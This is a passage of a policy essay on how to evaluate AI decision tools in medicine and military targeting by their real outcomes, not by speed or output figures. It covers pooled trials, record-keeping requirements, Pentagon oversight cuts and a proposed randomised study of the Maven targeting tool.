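Few organisations can enrol 13,500 people per group, let alone 148,000, but results from many sites can be pooled. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Deaths were 4% lower with kidney alerts, with a range from 11% lower to 3% higher. A further analysis suggested that a 10% reduction was unlikely, a question no single study had settled. Pooling also revealed a possible harm. In the Nanjing trial, 18.8% of patients in the alert group needed dialysis in hospital, compared with 15.9% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Across the pooled studies, dialysis was 16% more common with alerts, which chance was unlikely to explain. Doctors may simply have treated patients more actively, and Chen and colleagues rate this evidence as very uncertain,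 but the possible harm would be worth investigating.

Pooling studies gives a reliable estimate only if they are sound and measure the same thing. In one pooled analysis of 13 studies of kidney injury alerts, seven were not randomised. The pooled result suggested that alerts made kidney injury less likely to worsen, but results differed between the randomised and non-randomised studies, so the average is hard to interpret. Sites avoid much of this problem if they agree on definitions and a study design before they start.

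Another option is to measure a surrogate for the outcome, if earlier trials have shown that changing the surrogate changes the outcome. Breast-screening researchers partly did this with cancers found between screenings. The Nanjing trial shows the danger of relying on a surrogate without that evidence. Patients received more fluids, more tests and fewer harmful painkillers, which all looked like better care, but their outcomes were no better.

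For the rarest events, such as a strike on a school or a missed terrorist plot, the remaining option is a structured review of individual cases. Reviewers should draw cases at random from everything the tool touched, unlike the US intelligence agencies, which chose their own successes for the phone-records review. They should read the file as it stood at the time, without the tool's advice, and write down what they would have decided before seeing the advice and the result. This limits hindsight bias, and having two reviewers work separately can show how much the answers depend on the reviewer.

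Case review can show how a tool failed and whether it changed a decision, but it measures rare failures poorly. If reviewers check 300 random cases and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. At that rate, 130 of the 13,000 targets struck in the first month of the Iran war would have been wrong.

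## What would organisations have to record and require?

All these study designs depend on records kept while the tool was in use, and few rules require anyone to keep them. American rules for AI in medicine and government mostly concern whether a tool performs as expected and does no harm. The Pentagon has also cut the offices that could have asked for more.

### What current rules ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical AI devices for their similarity to an existing product. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that many AI devices are evaluated "primarily through retrospective testing or static benchmarks", which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a working hospital. The document is mainly about drift, the decline in a model's performance that can occur as patients, equipment or medical practice change. Clinical outcomes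 come up chiefly in a question about how developers use them to update their software, which a company could answer without comparing patients treated with and without its device. The document sets no requirements, since the agency was only asking for advice.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that medical diagnosis and crime forecasting are high-impact uses. Before using such a tool, an agency must run tests that "reflect expected real-world outcomes" and write an impact assessment that compares the tool's expected benefit with the agency's existing process.

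That is close to asking for a counterfactual, but the agency only has to forecast the benefit. Once the tool is in use, the agency must watch for faults and adverse impacts and update the assessment periodically, but nobody has to check whether the benefit occurred. A federal hospital could predict that a sepsis alert would save ten lives a year and comply without ever counting deaths. Adding one sentence to the requirements would fix this, by making the agency report after a year whether the predicted benefit occurred, based on outcomes with and without the tool.

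The memorandum also has large gaps. It excludes national security systems, which almost certainly include Maven, even though its list of high-impact uses mentions attacks that could injure people. Its risk rules exempt intelligence agencies, and it binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't cover city police or private hospitals. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

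Congress may fill part of the military gap. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares several Senate bills with the two chambers' versions of the annual defence bill. The Senate version would require realistic testing of AI used in targeting and a repository of its failures. The House version would require the Pentagon to set rules on auditing and testing software that influences decisions to use force. A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require tests with a realistic civilian presence. But few of the proposals specifically require reports of civilian harm, and none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of harm that AI contributed to. The chambers usually agree a final text in December or January.

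### Cuts at the Pentagon

Operational testing is the Pentagon's closest equivalent to an outcome test before a weapon enters service. It assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees this testing to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense memo that ordered the cut, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), puts the savings at more than $300 million a year and describes the lost functions as redundant or not required by law.

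The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list that year, or nearly four for each of the 45 remaining posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that staff were taking on more programmes, some in areas where they had no expertise. Those staff told the auditors that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

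The Pentagon's work on civilian harm also shrank. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions for preventing, recording and responding to civilian harm. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), and a platform for recording harm in a standard form was due that October. The Army then stopped funding the platform. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might not be complying with a policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance, and the Joint Staff disputed several of the findings.

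The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre went from 40 people to nine during 2025. The team at Central Command went from ten to one.

The Pentagon has also not settled how to judge the wider effort that Maven serves, a plan to connect the services' sensors and command systems. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that, six years into the effort, the department had no framework to guide its investments or track progress towards its goals. GAO lists all three of its recommendations as open. Measurable goals might still not measure outcomes, since the department could count connected systems instead. But without measurable goals, it has made Maven a permanent programme with no agreed way to tell whether the larger effort is working.

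### The minimum record

An organisation can start keeping good records long before it is ready for a trial. For every case involving the tool, an evaluator needs the following.

| What to record | For an air strike |
|---|---|
| Which decisions the tool touched | Every target it found, ranked or checked, including those nobody struck |
| What it advised | Its label, confidence and warnings, the software version, and the age of the images it used |
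| What the person did | Whether they accepted, changed or rejected the advice, and how long they took |
| The later outcome | Whether the site was still in use 30 days later, as judged by someone outside the unit |
| Harm | Civilians and friendly troops killed or injured, and homes, schools and hospitals damaged |

Hospitals already have much of this information because they log alerts, prescriptions and deaths. The US military often lacks it for strikes. Even its internal investigation of the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, which it called comprehensive, did not establish whether AI had helped choose the target.

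If nobody records which strikes used the tool, a researcher has to guess, and wrong guesses shrink the apparent effect. Suppose half of all strikes use the tool, and 20% of those harm civilians, compared with 10% of the rest. A researcher who sorts the strikes correctly 70% of the time will find rates of 17% and 13%. The gap falls from ten points to four, and a study would need roughly six times as many strikes to detect it. If the guesses are no better than chance, the gap disappears.

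Labelling the strikes should be feasible. According to Airwars, the agency that supplied Maven's image recognition models uses AI so routinely that it has a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. Somebody would have to record that label in the strike file.

Organisations would have to record the tool's advice as well as the final decision. An evaluator who had only the final decision at Minab couldn't tell whether the tool proposed the school as a target, warned against striking it or had nothing to do with it. They would also have to record the software version, because the military has changed Maven many times since the strike.

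Rejected advice can easily go unrecorded because no strike follows it. If a tool proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, one unit might reject 90 of the wrong ones and strike the other 910, so about 1% of its strikes would be mistakes. Another unit using the same tool might strike all 1,000, and 10% would be mistakes. Anyone who sees only the strikes might conclude that the units used different software.

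Organisations need someone independent to judge outcomes, partly because a busy unit has less time to look for its own mistakes. Suppose 10% of strikes harm civilians both before and after a command adopts a tool, and the command has enough staff to investigate 100 strikes a month. If it carries out 100 strikes a month, the staff find the ten that harmed civilians. If the tool raises the total to 1,000, they still find only about ten, so the recorded rate falls from 10% to 1%. Strikes then appear ten times safer, although about 90 harmful ones go unrecorded each month.

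Official records may omit much of the civilian harm in the Iran war. When Senator Mark Kelly asked Admiral Cooper at a Senate hearing how many civilians the war had killed or injured, Cooper referred to an investigation of "the one incident that we've had after more than 13,000 strikes" (Senator Kelly's office, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*). Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents. Some of those reports may be wrong or may concern Israeli strikes, but an evaluator who relied on the official figure would find almost no harm to compare.

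Organisations would have to record harm separately because their other records can be complete without it. An evaluator could find that a tool doubled the number of enemy sites put out of use without learning that it also doubled civilian deaths.

### A complete plan for a targeting tool

Records become evidence only when they can be compared with something. The plan below uses hypothetical numbers and is for a tool that gathers evidence on fixed sites, such as rocket workshops, and recommends whether to strike them.

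| Part of the plan | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Comparison | A computer draws lots for 1,400 sites. Staff review 700 with the tool's advice and 700 by the old method, under the same rules and the same commanders |
| Intended effect | The share of sites from which the enemy attacks in the 30 days after the decision |
| Civilian harm | Sites where a strike killed or injured civilians, total deaths, and deaths per strike |
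| Repeat strikes | Sites that forces hit again within 30 days |
| Safety rule | Staff see any warning that a site may be a home, school or hospital, in both groups |
| Stopping rule | At the halfway point, commanders suspend the tool if civilians came to harm at 20 more sites in its group |
| Evaluator | Investigators outside the chain of command, who don't know which group a site was in and who use outside reports as well as military ones |
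| Publication | Congress receives the plan before the first draw. Unclassified totals follow within six months of the last site, whatever they show |

The plan makes commanders write down why they expect the strikes to help. An article in Defense One (2026) argued that Maven puts tactics ahead of strategy, with no "causal mechanism" linking its targets to the aims of the war. In this plan, the mechanism is that destroying workshops should reduce rocket fire within a month. If it doesn't, either the tool chose the wrong workshops or workshops were the wrong thing to hit.

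Evaluators should count every site in the draw, including those that nobody strikes. Otherwise they would miss the benefit when the tool leads staff to leave a harmless building alone. Counting every site also shows when total deaths rise even though deaths per strike fall. Suppose staff using the old method strike 350 of their 700 sites and kill 70 civilians, or 0.20 per strike, while staff with the tool strike 600 and kill 90, or 0.15 per strike. Deaths per strike are a quarter lower with the tool, but 20 more civilians die. Whether the extra strikes were worth it depends on how many attacks they prevented, which the plan also measures.

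A site struck three times would add three successes to a count of targets struck. Under the plan, it counts as one site that took three attempts, because the first strike missed, the damage was slight or the enemy came back.

The sample size comes from the standard formula. If the enemy attacks from 40% of sites in the month after an old-style review, a study needs about 350 sites per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. Harm is rarer, and detecting a rise from 10% of sites to 15% takes about 680 per group, so the plan has 700. It would need more if neighbouring sites tend to have similar results. A study of this size cannot measure how often a tool contributes to a disaster like Minab, so investigators would also have to review every strike that harmed civilians and a random sample of the rest.

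Under the safety rule, both groups see warnings about schools and homes, so the lottery can't measure how many lives those warnings save. Investigators can only count how often a warning changed a decision.

### West Point's framework for mission effectiveness

In *An Analytic Framework for Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Automation* (2023), Mitchell, Sheffield and colleagues at West Point, the US Army's academy, tackled the same problem with a simulation. They noted that the Army had no validated way to assess AI decision aids in an operational setting. They consulted 32 experts and developed a method in which decision makers compare objectives in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, and a calculation turns their answers into weights. If a commander rates avoiding losses as three times as important as speed, for example, avoiding losses gets 75% of the weight and speed 25%. Each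 result from the simulation becomes a score out of 100, and the weighted scores add up to one figure for mission effectiveness.

The team simulated a battalion clearing a village, 30 times with an AI advantage and 30 times without. The simulator could not run a real AI tool, so they represented the advantage as better information, mainly by letting friendly forces move at up to 89 km an hour instead of about 4, and also by adding reconnaissance. The average score was 43.7 with the advantage and 39.6 without it, but the medians were almost identical (39.7 and 39.9). Friendly losses averaged 233 with the advantage and 238 without it. Losses in individual runs commonly ranged from about 180 to 300, so the difference of five could easily be due to chance.

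This is a test of whether a faster battalion does better. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator could not model a decision aid accurately. When the simulator produced no usable data for a measure, they gave both scenarios the same value. One of the six measures they did collect, the time from detecting a target to firing at it, describes speed. None concerns civilians, although the battalion was fighting in a village and had orders to avoid significant damage to buildings.

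The framework does make commanders state in advance how much of one aim they would give up for another, whereas the plan above leaves readers to weigh attacks prevented against civilians killed. But reporting only the total could hide a loss in civilian protection. Suppose mission success has 75% of the weight and civilian protection has 25%. If a tool raises the mission score from 80 to 90 and lowers the protection score from 60 to 40, the total rises from 75 to 77.5. Evaluators could use the weights and still publish each result separately.

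### Objections

Evaluators can assess a tool whose records are secret, but they have good reason to limit what they publish, because an enemy who knew which sites the tool misjudges would hide there. The oversight board that reviewed the NSA's phone records worked from classified files, and in May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how US Southern Command chooses its targets. An enemy would learn very little from totals for two groups of 700 sites.

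But access and publication both depend on people who may not like the results. A defence official told The Intercept that the civilian protection centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine American strikes in Yemen in 2025. The Pentagon has also held back its findings on Minab. An evaluator therefore needs legal authority to see the files and a publication date that officials can't change.

Commanders need not delay operations for the study, because staff review every site by one method or the other. The 1,400 sites are about a ninth of the targets that US and Israeli forces struck in the first month in Iran. The old method may be too slow for moving targets, so evaluators should leave those out of the lottery and test the tool on them in exercises. Commanders can use quiet periods to set up the record, so that it exists when a war starts.

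The cost is modest for the Pentagon. If investigating a site takes three working days, 1,400 sites take 4,200 days, or about 20 people working for a year. At an assumed $250,000 each, that is $5 million, roughly 0.2% of the $2.3 billion requested for Maven and its companion system. But 20 people is more than twice the staff the civilian protection centre has left. A small police force or hospital could not afford its own trial, but it could keep the minimum record and pool it with others. Software that only formats reports doesn't need an outcome study.

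The ethical objection to assigning a tool by lot is harder to answer. Patients die when a tool that works is withheld, as probably happened in the Taiwanese trial of heart-tracing alerts. But nobody knew beforehand that those alerts would help, and the kidney alerts in Nanjing didn't help. Drawing lots is defensible while nobody knows whether a tool works, as long as somebody checks the results during the trial and stops it when the answer becomes clear.

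Choosing at random how to review strikes is troubling because the people at risk can't consent. But the random choice doesn't decide whom to bomb, and without it the same people would face an untested tool. If commanders have good reason to think one review method is safer, they should use it everywhere. A less troubling option is to randomise only extra checks that can't be given to every target. A command with enough spare analysts to recheck a quarter of its targets could send them to the most worrying sites first, then choose at random among the others and see whether the extra check prevented harm.

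Enemies can also adapt by using decoys, which are known to hinder Maven, or by moving into schools once they learn what the software looks for. Because both groups of sites face the same enemy in the same weeks, the comparison stays fair, but its result may not hold a year later. Evaluators should therefore keep a small lottery running, perhaps 100 sites a month, and watch whether the gap closes. An enemy might respond to a strike by moving its rockets to the next village. Every site would then look like a success, so evaluators should also count attacks across the whole area.

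### Who gains from output figures

Speed and volume can dominate without anyone being dishonest, because output figures are ready within days, in time for a budget request or contract renewal, and nearly always make the tool look good. According to CSIS, Palantir says that the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years, and it is normal for a company to mention such growth. The government has also used such numbers in court. Just Security describes a sworn declaration from June 2026, in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI, in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited the company's chatbot with contributing to Maven workflows that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

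Critics also benefit from these figures. A thousand targets in a day makes a striking headline about reckless war, but the number is equally weak evidence of harm and of success.

The civilian protection centre is the clearest case of an organisation reporting speed in good faith, because the people who built its AI assistant want fewer civilians to die. The assistant helps staff analyse the civilian surroundings of an operation. According to the centre's annual report, it cut the time to produce an assessment by 97% in an Army exercise, which would reduce a full working day to about a quarter of an hour. The centre could measure time but not lives saved, because nobody dies in an exercise and the Pentagon had dropped the database that might have shown whether the assessments saved anyone in a real war.

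Whoever commissions an outcome study risks more than they stand to gain. A manager who has already announced that a tool is ten times faster gains little if a study confirms that it helps, and loses a great deal if it doesn't. Buyers could change this by requiring an evaluation plan with every bid, paying for the study separately, and releasing money for wider use only when the results are public. Payment should depend on finishing the study, not on a favourable result, or the vendor will have a reason to choose an easy comparison.
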